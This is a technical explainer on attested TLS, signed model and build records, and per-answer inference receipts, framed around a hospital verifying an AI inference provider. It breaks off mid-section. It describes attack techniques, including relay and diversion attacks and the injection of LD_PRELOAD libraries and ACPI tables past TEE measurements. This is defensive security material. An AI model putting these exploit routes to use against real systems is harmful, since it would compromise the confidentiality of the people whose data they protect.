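Most encrypted web traffic uses TLS (Transport Layer Security). Each connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and the server exchange public values, compute the same secret from them and derive encryption keys. The server also signs the handshake with the private key that matches its certificate. Normally a certificate authority has issued that certificate for the server's hostname, so the client learns whose server it has reached. Attested TLS also gives the client an attestation report.

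*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) sorts the designs by when the machine produces the evidence. Sardar uses ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

| When the machine produces the evidence | What developers have to change | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Certificate arrangements and the application | Replay, diversion |
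| During the handshake | TLS itself and the application | Diversion, relay |
| After the handshake | The application | None known |

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) identifies the diversion problem in Intel's RA-TLS design and in a draft submitted to the IETF. Both send the attestation evidence in place of the ordinary certificate, so the client learns which software the server runs but no longer learns whose server it is. Slides from FOSDEM (2026) add that the measurement doesn't include the hostname, so a connection meant for one data centre can end up at another that runs the same software.

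That is a risk because a machine with the right measurement may still be compromised. According to *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an IETF draft, an attacker who controls the network needs the attestation key of just one machine, anywhere in the world. The attacker could then send the patient notes to that machine, and all the hospital's checks would pass.

Sending an ordinary certificate as well as the evidence keeps outsiders from diverting the connection. It does less against the provider, which owns the hostname and can point it at any machine. The hospital could accept reports only from a list of known chips, but Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues ask how a customer would get the right identifiers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes evidence of which organisation owns the machine. This would help if the provider rents its servers from a large cloud company whose buildings the hospital trusts,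 but if the provider owns the servers, the evidence would only identify the party the hospital already doubts.

The second result concerns relays. In a relay, the client accepts genuine evidence from a genuine machine but has set up its encryption keys with somebody else. Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet reported the result in *Intra-handshake.fail*, a paper for the security conference ESORICS 2026. They started with a protocol in which they had already fixed diversion, and tested whether the evidence belonged to the connection. Suppose the client accepts evidence *e* on a connection with secret *a*, and the attested machine produced *e* on a connection with secret *b*. The protocol passes this test if *a* = *b* in every case.

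They tried seven ways of filling the report data. Four used a single value: the random number that every TLS client sends, a separate nonce, a number computed from the client's first message, or the server's public key. The other three combined these values. None of the seven prevented relays. The test covered relays, not diversion, although SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* presents the two as one flaw.

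All seven failed because none includes a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. Anyone who sees the client's first message can read or compute the first three values, and the public key isn't secret. A fresh nonce shows when the machine made the evidence, but not which connection the evidence belongs to. The digest of the public key identifies the endpoint, as long as nobody else has the private key. The five steps above use that digest with a nonce, one of the seven combinations, so they also depend on nobody else having the private key.

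How serious this is depends on how hard the private key is to steal. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of security flaws, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, an open-source system for running AI in confidential virtual machines. An attacker must first extract the TLS private key from the TEE, through physical access or a side channel. The entry dates from March 2026, when no patch was available. Its severity score of 7.5 out of 10 seems high for the hospital's case, because a provider that can already read secrets out of the TEE could probably read the notes there too. The flaw also lets a provider with a stolen key answer from an unprotected machine. Cocos AI generates a new key for each connection, so a thief has little time to use one, whereas a key that lasts for weeks is a better target.

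The projects concerned mostly accepted the finding:

- In Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina's *TLS and TEEs*, the Cocos AI developers agreed that their protocol depends entirely on the private key staying in the TEE, and called this too much to rest on one assumption. They planned to tie the evidence to the handshake first and to look at attestation after the handshake later.
- Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July that its product, Contrast, was open to relay attacks.
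- The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its prototype in July.
- Privasys archived its handshake designs in September and moved to attestation after the handshake.

These dates come from Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, who still listed Contrast and Meta's system for WhatsApp as vulnerable in September. By then Meta had revised its specification to use a nonce and the public key, but that combination is one of the seven.

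At the IETF, the draft that Sardar and Dubeyko's group had analysed was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July. A successor still puts evidence in the handshake and adds a second round of attestation afterwards. Sardar's group argues that the second round may stop relays, and that the first then adds only complexity. Their document is also a draft, which they submitted themselves, so it doesn't represent the IETF's position. The IETF's working group on the subject, SEAT, includes formal analysis in its charter, which Sardar says is a first there.

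Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation. Anjuna sells confidential computing software, but Sardar's results support its argument, since he knows of no attack on designs that attest after the handshake. By then both ends have the finished encryption keys, so the software can put a value derived from them in the report data. The client has to wait to send the patient notes until the evidence passes. It can also ask for new evidence later on the same connection, which helps if the connection stays open all day.

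Another approach does not modify the service's own software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TLSLatch, which attests that the server's public value for the current handshake came from inside the protected machine and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. Since the shared secret depends on that value, a stolen certificate key shouldn't be enough to take over the connection. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) proposes guarding the key itself with an SVSM, a small program that runs inside the virtual machine with more privileges than its operating system.

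### A certificate for one answer

An attested connection is evidence only to the hospital. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the same encryption keys, so the hospital could have written the transcript itself, and a court would have no reason to believe it. The receipt in step 5 solves this, because only the provider's machine can sign it. The hospital still needs the attested connection, because without it the provider could read the notes on the way, and the receipt for their summary would still be correct.

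There are two ways to sign an answer. The software can put the answer's digest in the report data and request a new report from the processor each time, which avoids having a long-lived signing key that someone could steal. Alternatively, it can use one report to certify a key and then sign thousands of receipts with that key, so the processor doesn't have to produce a report for every request.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried the first approach on one workstation. The experiment used a software imitation of a TPM, a security chip that stores measurements in registers and signs them. Sokolov put a stand-in for the model's digest in one register and combined the digest of an agent's recorded result with a fresh nonce in the signed data. He then ran four cases:

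| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Correct state, fresh nonce | Attested |
| Different model digest in the register | Contested: the signature is valid but the register doesn't match |
| Old signed data with a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged result with genuine signed data | Rejected |

All four came out as expected from the design, which shows that the parts fit together. As Sokolov makes clear, this does not show that the design can resist a real attacker. The chip was emulated, so it offered no hardware protection. The checking program compared signatures, nonces and registers but did not trace the key to a manufacturer. The agent's record was synthetic, and Sokolov has not yet tested his verdicts against the output of a real verifier. The run covered only one kind of failure for each verdict, and the "model" was a label not computed from any weights. Sokolov names a test on real hardware with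 a real model as the next step.

A receipt from real hardware shows only that the attested program produced this summary from these notes. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so another run on the same notes could produce a different summary with an equally valid receipt. Sokolov explains that an outsider could reproduce the answer only if the attested state also fixed the sampling settings, the state of the random number generator and the numerical software.

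This lets the provider choose among answers if it can submit requests on the hospital's behalf. It could request ten summaries, discard nine and deliver the one it prefers with a genuine receipt. The nonce would prevent this only if the program refused to use the same one twice. An attested connection prevents it because the provider never sees the notes and so can't resubmit them.

The receipt is also accurate only if the measured program computes all the digests correctly. Tsyrulnikov says that the model digest in his format doesn't by itself prove that the machine loaded those weights. The hospital still has to verify the attestation report and know how the program loads the model. Receipts can also leak information. Anyone who has the receipt for a yes-or-no answer can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches, so the hospital should store receipts as carefully as the notes.

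In late 2026, attested connections are commercially available, but receipts have no settled standard. Tinfoil's clients check the machine's key before they send data, and each response includes the name of the machine that served it. The client can trust that name because it arrives over the verified connection, but it isn't a signed record for an auditor. According to the Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026), every machine on the foundation's SecretVM platform returns, on request, an Intel-signed token containing the fingerprint of the machine's TLS certificate. The token identifies the machine and the connection but doesn't identify a particular answer.

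Tsyrulnikov's format covers single answers, including digests of their input and output. It is one person's draft and expires in January 2027. Its first version supports AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX, so a provider on AMD SEV-SNP could not use it. It covers only the CPU's evidence, and under the draft, no one may present a receipt as proof that the GPU was in confidential mode. The hospital would have to get that assurance from the boot-time GPU check.

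*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found a similar gap between parts and finished systems. Of twenty mechanisms for governing AI while it is in use, fifteen have commercial building blocks in production. But that readiness assumes the company running the model will cooperate, and the hospital wants evidence because it can't assume that.

### When a request passes through several TEEs

In large services, a router usually chooses which machine will run the model, and the hospital's connection ends at the router. If the router runs on an ordinary server, the evidence can't tie the hospital's request to the machine that ran the model.

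Tinfoil runs its router in a TEE as well. The client verifies the router, and the router verifies each model machine before it forwards anything:

1. The router fetches the model machine's report and checks the signature against the chip vendor's certificates.
2. It looks up the latest release in the public code repository for that model and reads the expected measurement from a signed record.
3. It compares the two measurements and never sends requests to a machine that doesn't match.
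4. It records the machine's TLS key and uses it for every request to that machine.

The router repeats the check periodically and whenever a machine's TLS key changes. Tinfoil's ordinary servers, outside the TEEs, supply the list of machines but can't change which repository belongs to which model, because that mapping is part of the router's program and is included in its measurement. The hospital can therefore rely on the router's measurement for this check, as it does for the GPU check at boot.

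However, the router's measurement fixes only the repository, not the release. If Tinfoil published a new release that ran the hospital's model at 8 bits, the router would accept it, and the router's measurement would stay the same. The change would appear in a public log, but the hospital would have to check the log to notice it. The hospital can also read the router's list of currently accepted releases, measurements and machines over the verified connection. Its client could compare the listed measurement for its model with the one in the contract before sending each batch of notes. The hospital may not be able to check the model machine directly, because those machines restrict incoming connections.

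Each extra TEE adds code for the hospital's engineers to read, another machine whose keys must stay secret, and another receipt to check. If one TEE removes patients' names from the notes and a second summarises the result, the hospital needs a receipt from each, and the output digest in the first receipt must equal the input digest in the second. Without that match, the provider could give the second TEE different notes and still show two valid receipts. Tsyrulnikov leaves such chains to a later version of his format, so for now a provider that uses several TEEs has to define its own way of linking the receipts.

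## Writing the signed statement

So far, the hospital's receipt is a signature over four values in a row: the digests of the weights, notes and summary, and a nonce. The hospital's software is written for that order, but an auditor who opens the file two years later can't tell which 32 bytes identify the weights, or what the provider meant to promise about them. Standard formats give every value a name and every claim a type, so a program can check statements from signers its developers have never dealt with.

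### The parts of a statement

A signed statement has four parts and sometimes a fifth:

1. The subject is the thing that the statement concerns, identified by its digest.
2. The type tells the reader what kind of claim follows and which fields to expect.
3. The claim gives the details.
4. The signature covers the subject, the type and the claim together.
5. An entry in a transparency log makes the statement public.

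in-toto, an open-source framework for recording how people produce software, defines the first three parts in in-toto's *Statement layer specification*. It calls the claim a "predicate". Verifiers match subjects purely by digest, so a provider can't pass off a statement about one model as a statement about another by changing the name in it.

A subject can have several digests from different hash functions, and a file needs to match only one of them. If a statement lists a SHA-1 digest beside the SHA-256 one and the hospital's software accepts either, someone who can produce a SHA-1 collision could substitute another file. The hospital should configure its software to accept only SHA-256 or a stronger hash function.

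A signature covers bytes, and the same claims can be written as different bytes, for example if a program puts the fields in another order. Signers usually put in-toto statements in a DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which stores the exact bytes they signed. Kettle, the attested build system, instead prescribes one way of writing each document, so that every verifier computes the same digest.

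CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends treating each statement as a claim made by its signer. The reader first decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature, and only then relies on the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, the reader knows who made it and can stop trusting that signer. Claims can cover more than files and builds. For example, an outside evaluator could sign a statement that the hospital's model reached a certain score on a medical benchmark, with the model's digest as the subject.

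Three formats cover most of what the hospital needs:

| | OpenSSF model signature | SLSA build provenance | Attested Inference Receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | The model's publisher | The build service | The inference server, inside the TEE |
| What the digests identify | The model's files | The finished program | One request and its answer |
| Claim | I published these files together | This source produced this program | This model gave this answer on this machine |
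| How often | Once per model version | Once per build | Once per request |

### The model signature

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes signing a whole model with one signature, which covers a list of all its files, including the configuration and the tokenizer, and their digests. Signing each file separately would be weaker because people could then mix signed files from different versions, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. The hospital might receive genuine weights from one release and a genuine chat template from another, and every signature would be valid.

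The signature has three layers:

- The innermost layer is an in-toto statement with the file list.
- A DSSE envelope holds the statement and the signature.
- A Sigstore bundle adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

The result is one small file, by default `model.sig`, that sits beside the model, so the publisher doesn't have to modify the model itself.

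Sources describe the innermost layer differently. The package page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describes the subject as the files and their digests. In the project's discussions, ralphbean's *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* describes it as a single root hash for the whole model. *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* fits the second description, since its verifier reads the file list from the predicate and then checks an overall digest. An engineer writing software to read these signatures should inspect a real one first.

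Publishers can sign with an ordinary key, with a certificate, or with Sigstore's "keyless" method. For the keyless method, the publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a short-lived certificate for a fresh key, and the signing tool records the signing in a public log. The publisher has no long-lived key that could be stolen. Because the certificate soon expires, the verifier uses the time in the log to confirm that the publisher signed while it was valid. An automated build can also sign this way, with the path of the build script in its repository as its identity.

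The verification command takes the expected identity and the company that vouches for it as inputs. The hospital has to get both from a source other than the download, because anyone with a Google account can alter the model and sign the result with a signature that is valid for their own identity.

CoSAI recommends signing a model at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. NVIDIA has signed every model in its own catalogue since March 2025.

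### What a transparency log adds

Sigstore's public log, Rekor, stores its entries in a hash tree, so its operator can add entries but can't quietly change or remove old ones. To show that a statement is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. The verifier uses these to compute the root and checks that it matches the published one. If the tree is binary, a proof for a log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the tree still contains the older one.

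A publisher can watch the log for entries under its own identity, and one it doesn't recognise means that somebody else has signed in its name. The log also makes it harder for a provider to treat one customer differently. Suppose the provider builds an inference server with a cheaper engine for the hospital alone. If the hospital accepts only builds whose records are in the public log, the provider has to publish a record of that build where competitors and researchers can find it. Both benefits depend on somebody reading the log.

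The log operator doesn't check whether statements are true. Tsyrulnikov adds that a log gives independent evidence of the time by which a receipt existed, but doesn't show when the model ran or whether any receipts are missing. If the provider answered 1,000 requests and submitted 990 receipts, the log would look complete. The hospital's client could close this gap by refusing any summary that arrives without proof that its receipt is in the log.

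The IETF published an architecture for such logs in June 2026 as RFC 9943, from its working group on supply chain integrity, transparency and trust (SCITT). In SCITT, a "receipt" is the proof that a statement is in the log, not a receipt for an answer. Tsyrulnikov's receipts lack some fields that such a log needs, so a provider would have to wrap each one in a second signed statement.

Public logs suit statements about models and builds, which are few and contain no secrets. Receipts for patient summaries are a poor fit because, even though they contain digests instead of text, they show when the hospital made requests and how many. The hospital could keep its receipts private and periodically log one digest for each batch.

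### The build record

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification for the security of software production. Its build provenance format is a predicate inside an in-toto statement. Suppose a build service compiles the provider's machine image and signs this record:

| Field | Value in the hospital's case | What the hospital can do with it |
|---|---|---|
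| `subject` | Machine image, digest `62e4` | Compare it with the digest of the published image |
| `buildType` | Image recipe, version 1 | Look up how to read the other fields |
| `externalParameters` | The provider's repository, branch `main` | Compare it with the repository that its engineers read |
| `internalParameters` | Intel TDX, builder version 0.4 | Take the build service's word |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Commit `a1b2`, inference engine `77c0`, GPU driver `e05d` | Check that the commit is the one its engineers read |
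| `builder.id` | The build service | Decide whether to trust the service |
| `metadata` | Start and finish times | Take the build service's word |

The third row is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the provider copies its public repository to another address, adds code that lowers the precision, and builds from the copy. The build service signs a truthful record, the signature is valid, and the subject matches the image. Only the repository address and the commit differ from what the hospital expects. SLSA therefore requires verifiers to check the external parameters, and recommends rejecting a record with unexpected ones. The hospital doesn't need to check the internal parameters, because the build service sets them and the hospital has already decided to trust it.

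The statement records the branch name that the provider requested, such as `main`, and its dependencies include the digest of the commit that the service fetched. SLSA treats the dependency list as best effort, so a build may have used a library that isn't listed. SLSA also advises developers to move settings such as compiler options into the source code, so that the commit digest covers them and verifiers have fewer parameters to check.

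The build service's identifier stands for everything a verifier must trust in order to believe the record, including the service's hardware and staff. Verifiers should accept only specific pairs of signer and build service. For example, a verifier can accept GitHub's signature on a record from GitHub's own build service, but not on one from Google's, because GitHub can't vouch for builds there.

SLSA grades builds in three levels. At level 1, the build record may be unsigned, in which case anyone can forge it. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key out of reach of the build scripts. Kettle aims for level 3 by using the processor's key. It places the record's digest in the report data of the hardware report, so Arko and Asad treat that report as the signature and leave out the separate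 envelope. Build scripts can't reach the key, but until Kettle has an inner sandbox, a hostile script could get a false record signed without it.

Kettle also combines the digests of all its inputs in a hash tree and puts the root in the record. A provider with proprietary packages can then prove that the build used a particular library, such as a patched version, without revealing the other inputs. This proof can't show that the build included nothing harmful.

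### The receipt for one answer

The IETF's Entity Attestation Token (EAT), published in April 2025 as RFC 9711, is a general format for claims that a device or program makes about itself. It leaves many choices open, so each use needs a profile, a document that fixes which claims a token must contain and how to sign them. The Attested Inference Receipt (AIR) is a profile for a single answer from a model. It encodes the claims in CBOR, a compact binary relative of JSON, and signs them with Ed25519, a common signature algorithm. A typical receipt takes less than 1 KB.

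Draft 02 of AIR, from July 2026, is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months. Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, wrote both of the implementations the draft lists. There are rival drafts, and one of them, *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), from August, leaves open what a program in a TEE can assert about the machine that ran it and refers readers to AIR on that question. AIR is still worth studying because it specifies every field and how far a reader can rely on each one.

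Two fields name the model and its version, in words that the provider chooses. A third, `model_hash`, holds the weights digest, and an optional fourth declares how the provider computed it. The draft allows three methods:

- `sha256-single` is the digest of one weights file.
- `sha256-concat` is the digest of all the weights files joined end to end, in order of file name.
- `sha256-manifest` is the digest of a list that gives each file's own digest and can include the tokenizer and configuration.

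The third method is the best choice for a model of many files. The second leaves out the chat template, which can contain a backdoor, and doesn't record where one file ends and the next begins. But the draft doesn't specify the layout of the third method's list, so two honest parties could compute different digests. The contract should name the exact list, and the one the developer signed in the model signature would work. A provider that uses Modelwrap's root hash would have to leave the method out of the statement, because none of the three methods describes a disk's hash tree. The hospital could still compare the provider's root hash with its own.

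`request_hash` and `response_hash` are digests of the notes and the summary, respectively. The server's code determines which bytes it hashes, and these may differ from the model's input. If the server adds a hidden prompt after hashing the request, the digest will still match the hospital's copy. Only someone who has read the measured code can rule this out. The contract should also specify whether each digest covers only the text or the whole message containing it. Otherwise, the hospital may not be able to reproduce the digest.

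`attestation_doc_hash` is the digest of the hardware's attestation document, and `enclave_measurements` repeats the measurements from it. The draft labels them `pcr0` to `pcr4` on both Amazon and Intel hardware. On Intel TDX, `pcr0` means MRTD and `pcr1` to `pcr4` mean RTMR0 to RTMR3. A separate field identifies the platform. `eat_nonce` contains the hospital's nonce and is optional, but a hospital that wants evidence should require it.

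The statement has no field for precision, so the evidence for bf16 is still the measured settings file. The statement also omits sampling settings such as the temperature. Tsyrulnikov lists these settings as candidates for a later version but expects them to be of limited use, because a verifier generally couldn't repeat the computation exactly to confirm them.

### A complete receipt

Suppose the provider runs the model on Intel TDX and returns this receipt with one patient's summary. The digests are invented and shortened to four characters; real digests have 64 or more. "Rebuild" means the hospital, or someone it trusts, can compute the value independently.

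| Field | Value | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | "Example Provider" | Signer's word |
| `iat` (time) | 2 December 2026, 09:14:07 | Signer's word; a log entry would show the latest possible time |
| `cti` (receipt number) | `5f0a` | Signer's word; the hospital can reject repeats |
| `eat_profile` (format) | AIR version 1 | Signer's word; the only value allowed |
| `eat_nonce` | `c4d9` | The hospital's own record of its nonce |
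| `model_id` | "contract-model-70b" | Signer's word |
| `model_version` | "1.0" | Signer's word |
| `model_hash` | `9b27` | Rebuild: the hospital hashes the public files |
| `model_hash_scheme` | `sha256-manifest` | Signer's word; the rebuild would expose an error |
| `request_hash` | `e310` | Rebuild: the hospital hashes the notes it sent |
| `response_hash` | `48fa` | Rebuild: the hospital hashes the summary it received |
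| `attestation_doc_hash` | `d65c` | Hardware: the document with this digest has a signature that leads to Intel |
| `enclave_measurements` | MRTD `11ab`, RTMR0 `20cd`, RTMR1 `37ef`, RTMR2 `4a90`, RTMR3 `5b12` | Hardware, if they equal the values in that document; a rebuild or a logged build record connects them to source code |
| `policy_version` | "2026-11" | Signer's word |
| `sequence_number` | 418 | Signer's word |
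| `execution_time_ms` | 6,200 | Signer's word |
| `memory_peak_mb` | 152,300 | Signer's word |
| `security_mode` | "production" | Signer's word, which counts for nothing |
| Signature | Made with receipt key `a8f3` | Hardware: the report data in document `d65c` covers this key |

Twelve of the eighteen fields depend on the signing program to report them accurately. The hospital has checked that program's measurement, so if the engineers have read the program and found that it reports accurately, they have reason to believe those fields. Otherwise, the fields are only as reliable as the provider. The `model_hash` row also depends on the program, because the rebuild shows only which model the receipt identifies.

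The time in the statement comes from the machine's clock, which the provider may influence. The hospital can bound the signing time without trusting that clock. If it picked the nonce `c4d9` at 09:14:01, the program signed after that, and a log entry from 09:15 would show that the program signed before then. An auditor has to trust the hospital to use the first bound, since the nonce proves freshness only to the party that chose it.

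The draft also requires `attestation_doc_hash` to refer to the same document that covers the receipt key. In July 2026, Cyntrisec's own software met this requirement only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. On TDX, the hash referred to a document created when the machine started, while a separate document covered the key. Under the draft's rules, such a receipt is a signed log entry, not evidence that a TEE produced the answer. A hospital whose provider uses TDX should ask which document the hash refers to.

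### Embedding the evidence or referring to it

A statement can include the hardware's attestation document or only its digest. AIR includes only the digest. The document stays the same for as long as the server keeps its key, so including it would repeat the same few kilobytes in every receipt. But if nobody keeps the document, an auditor can't confirm the hardware's signature or the measurements from the digest alone.

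The hospital therefore has to keep more than the receipts:

- the attestation document, byte for byte, because re-encoding it would change its digest;
- Intel's certificates and revocation data from that time, which the digest doesn't cover;
- the public key for the receipts, which isn't in the receipt, and the other values that went into the report data;
- the notes, the summary and the list of model files, so that somebody can hash them again.

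The second and third items are easy to forget. On Nitro, the attestation document can contain the receipt key itself, but on TDX the report data has room only for a digest, so the auditor needs the original values to recompute it. The hospital should collect all of this when it first connects to a machine, because the provider has little reason to preserve evidence for a dispute it might lose.

Sharif's (2026) *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, an Internet-Draft that expired in October 2026, takes the opposite approach. The provider signs a record for each deployment and embeds the hardware's document in it, along with the public key for verifying signed answers. The deployment record also contains the digest of the record for the weights, which contains the digest of the record for the training data. If the provider serves a quantized copy, another record links it to the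 original and gives the rounding error for each layer. An auditor can follow the digests back from the deployment to the training data.

Embedding the hardware's document keeps it from getting lost, but doesn't show that it came from the machine that signed the answers. Sharif doesn't require the document to cover the signing key, and none of the steps for checking the full chain examines the document. A provider could therefore embed a genuine document from one machine and sign answers on another. The signature on each answer also refers to the deployment record by a name that the provider assigns, not by its digest, so the provider could later replace the record. If the hardware has signed something that covers a receipt's key, a short digest in that receipt is better evidence than a complete document without that link.

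A model publisher may want to ship a build record and test results beside the model, and could include their digests in the model signature. ralphbean explains that if a company copies the model into its own store and deletes one of those documents, the signature no longer matches the files, so the company has to drop the signature too. The proposed solution is a single file to which each party appends its own signed statement about the model's digest. Anyone can then add or remove a statement without affecting the others.

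### What a program claims about its own security

The receipt's `security_mode` field can be "production" or "evaluation". Tsyrulnikov tells verifiers to give the value "production" no weight, because the program writes it about itself. A dishonest server would write "production" whether or not it was true. The field is useful only when an honest server on a test machine writes "evaluation" to warn that nobody should rely on its output, and the hospital should reject that receipt.

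EAT's designers reached a similar conclusion. An earlier version had a claim in which a device stated its own security level, but the IETF working group removed it before publication. The hospital can get the same information from the attestation document. On TDX, for example, the debug bit shows whether the provider can read the machine's memory, and the hardware reports that bit in a document that the inference server can't alter.

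The same reasoning applies to `enclave_measurements`, although the field looks like hardware evidence. The server copies the measurements into the receipt and could write any numbers there, so they become evidence only when the hospital compares each one with the signed document. The server could also leave some out. The draft makes RTMR2 and RTMR3 optional, but on some platforms, such as Phala's, these registers record the command line and the application. A receipt without them could match the document in every value it lists and still fail to identify the inference engine or its precision, so the hospital's software has to require every register that matters.

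AIR also requires verifiers to reject a receipt with any claim that the draft doesn't define, so a provider can't add a reassuring field of its own. For most of its format, SLSA instead tells readers to ignore fields they don't recognise. Build services can therefore add information without breaking older software, but ignoring an added field must never make a verifier accept something it would otherwise refuse.

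### One key for one purpose

Tsyrulnikov requires the server to use separate keys for its encrypted connections and its receipts, and forbids using the receipt key for any other task, such as signing login tokens or audit logs.

A signature made for one purpose could pass for another. Suppose the server also uses its receipt key to prove its identity by signing random bytes that a client sends. The provider could write a summary itself, assemble a receipt for it, and send the bytes of that receipt in place of random ones. The server would sign them, and the provider would have a valid receipt for a summary that the model never wrote. The provider can't get such a signature if the key signs only receipts and the measured program assembles each one itself.

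A second key costs little, because one digest in the report data can cover both. For TDX, the draft gives this construction:

report data = SHA-512(label ‖ platform ‖ version ‖ *pk*(connection) ‖ *pk*(receipt) ‖ *n* ‖ other evidence)

SHA-512 produces 64 bytes, which exactly fills the field. The label is fixed text that marks the digest as belonging to this format, so nobody can reuse it in another protocol. The program also writes the label, the platform name, each key and the nonce with its own length in front. Without the lengths, two different sets of values could produce the same bytes when joined, and so the same digest.

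Even if a key signs only receipts, anyone who collects receipts from several customers can use it to see which ones came from the same server. Where this matters, Tsyrulnikov suggests using a separate key for each customer or changing keys regularly. Each new key needs its own attestation document, which the hospital has to check and keep.

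## Checking the evidence, and how checks have failed

By now the provider has sent the hospital an attestation report with its certificates, a settings file, a build record and a receipt for each summary. This evidence protects the patient notes only if the verifier compares it with what the hospital expects and blocks the notes when something differs. The hospital can build the verifier into the client software that sends the notes.

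### The procedure

| Step | What the verifier checks | What gets through if it accepts a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature chain and revocation | The report's signature leads to the chip vendor's root certificate, and the vendor has revoked no certificate in between | A report that somebody wrote on an ordinary computer |
| 2. Firmware version | The version in the vendor's certificate matches the report and meets the hospital's minimum | A report from firmware with a known hole, which may contain a false measurement |
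| 3. Debug state | Debugging is off, and the machine's other policy settings are as agreed | A machine with the right measurement whose memory the provider can read |
| 4. Measurement | It equals a reference value that the hospital got independently of the machine | Any software at all, including a server that copies the notes |
| 5. GPU result | The measured software checks the GPU and stops on failure, or the GPU's own report passes | A device that imitates a GPU, or a real GPU with its protection off |
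| 6. Weights digest | The measured settings name the contracted model's digest | A cheaper or altered model |
| 7. Key and nonce | The report data covers this connection's key and the hospital's nonce | An old report, or one from a different machine |
| 8. Log entry | The right transparency log contains this release, and the entry is recent | A special build for this hospital that no outsider can find |
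| 9. Local policy | The evidence meets the hospital's own rules on releases, processors, age and receipt fields | Genuine evidence about a machine or release that the hospital never agreed to |

The order matters because later checks rely on earlier ones. The measurement in step 4 can't be trusted until the signature check passes, and the signature proves little if the firmware has a known vulnerability, since an attacker who controls the firmware can make it sign any measurement. Step 6 proves nothing unless step 4 has passed.

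The verifier should treat a missing answer as a failure. If it can't get a vendor's revocation data, it has to refuse the connection, so an outage at the vendor could stop the hospital's summaries. Storing certificates and revocation lists that are still valid reduces this risk.

The revocation check in step 1 also covers only AMD's intermediate certificates, according to *Security and Privacy Assessment* by Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) of the security firm NCC Group. The certificate for a single chip's key is valid for seven years, and AMD has no list on which to revoke it. If someone extracts the key from one chip, reports signed with that key will keep passing step 1, and the hospital can exclude the chip only under its own policy in step 9.

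### Where the reference values come from

In the strictest arrangement for step 4, the hospital keeps a list of approved measurements in its own configuration. An engineer adds a value after rebuilding the release or checking its attested build. This ties the provider's update schedule to the hospital's, because a machine with a new measurement can't receive notes until the engineer has approved that measurement. During a changeover, the list needs both the old and new values, and someone has to delete the old one afterwards.

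A service with millions of users can't easily work this way. WhatsApp runs some AI features in TEEs, and its owner, Meta, releases a new machine image about once a week, so every phone would need a new list of accepted measurements each time. The app instead accepts any measurement that an outside company, Cloudflare, has signed for publication in a log. The machine sends this signed record with its attestation report, so the phone needs only Cloudflare's public key to check the record.

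That merges steps 4 and 8 and weakens step 4. Cloudflare's signature shows that Meta published the measurement, not that anyone examined the software behind it. A hospital with one provider and a few releases a year can keep its own list and use the log as a second check.

### How WhatsApp's checks failed

WhatsApp's service, Private Processing, runs language models on users' messages, for example to summarise unread ones, in AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The app on the phone is the verifier. Meta hired two security firms to review the system during development. At one of them, Trail of Bits, six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes their findings. The consultants counted Meta's own engineers, including those who control the host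 machines, among the possible attackers, so they were asking roughly the same question about Meta that the hospital asks about its provider.

They found 28 issues and rated eight as high severity. In all eight, the evidence could have looked right while the system was unsafe.

#### Inputs that the measurement missed

When a virtual machine started, it read settings and certificates from a disk supplied by the host. The processor had already measured the machine, so the disk's contents didn't affect the measurement. One file on the disk set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. On Linux, the variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load an extra library before any others. An insider could have put a malicious library on the disk and pointed `LD_PRELOAD` at it. The machine copied every JSON file from one folder, where it expected the log's signed records,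 so naming the library `evil.json` would have been enough to get it copied. The library would then have run with full privileges, and the measurement would still have been correct.

Meta's fix limits the file to a fixed set of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters and can contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

The host also supplied the machine's ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system and can contain small programs that the kernel runs while it boots. The consultants created a table for a nonexistent device and used it to write a value of their choice into the machine's memory. A malicious table could have read memory too. The tables weren't part of the initial memory that the processor measures, so again the measurement stayed the same.

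Meta fixed this by switching to a bootloader based on Google's Project Oak. The launch measurement now covers a digest of the expected tables, and the bootloader compares the tables it receives with that digest. The hospital's engineers should look for the same weakness in the provider's source code by listing everything the software accepts from the host after launch and finding the code that checks each item.

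#### Reports that the client believed too easily

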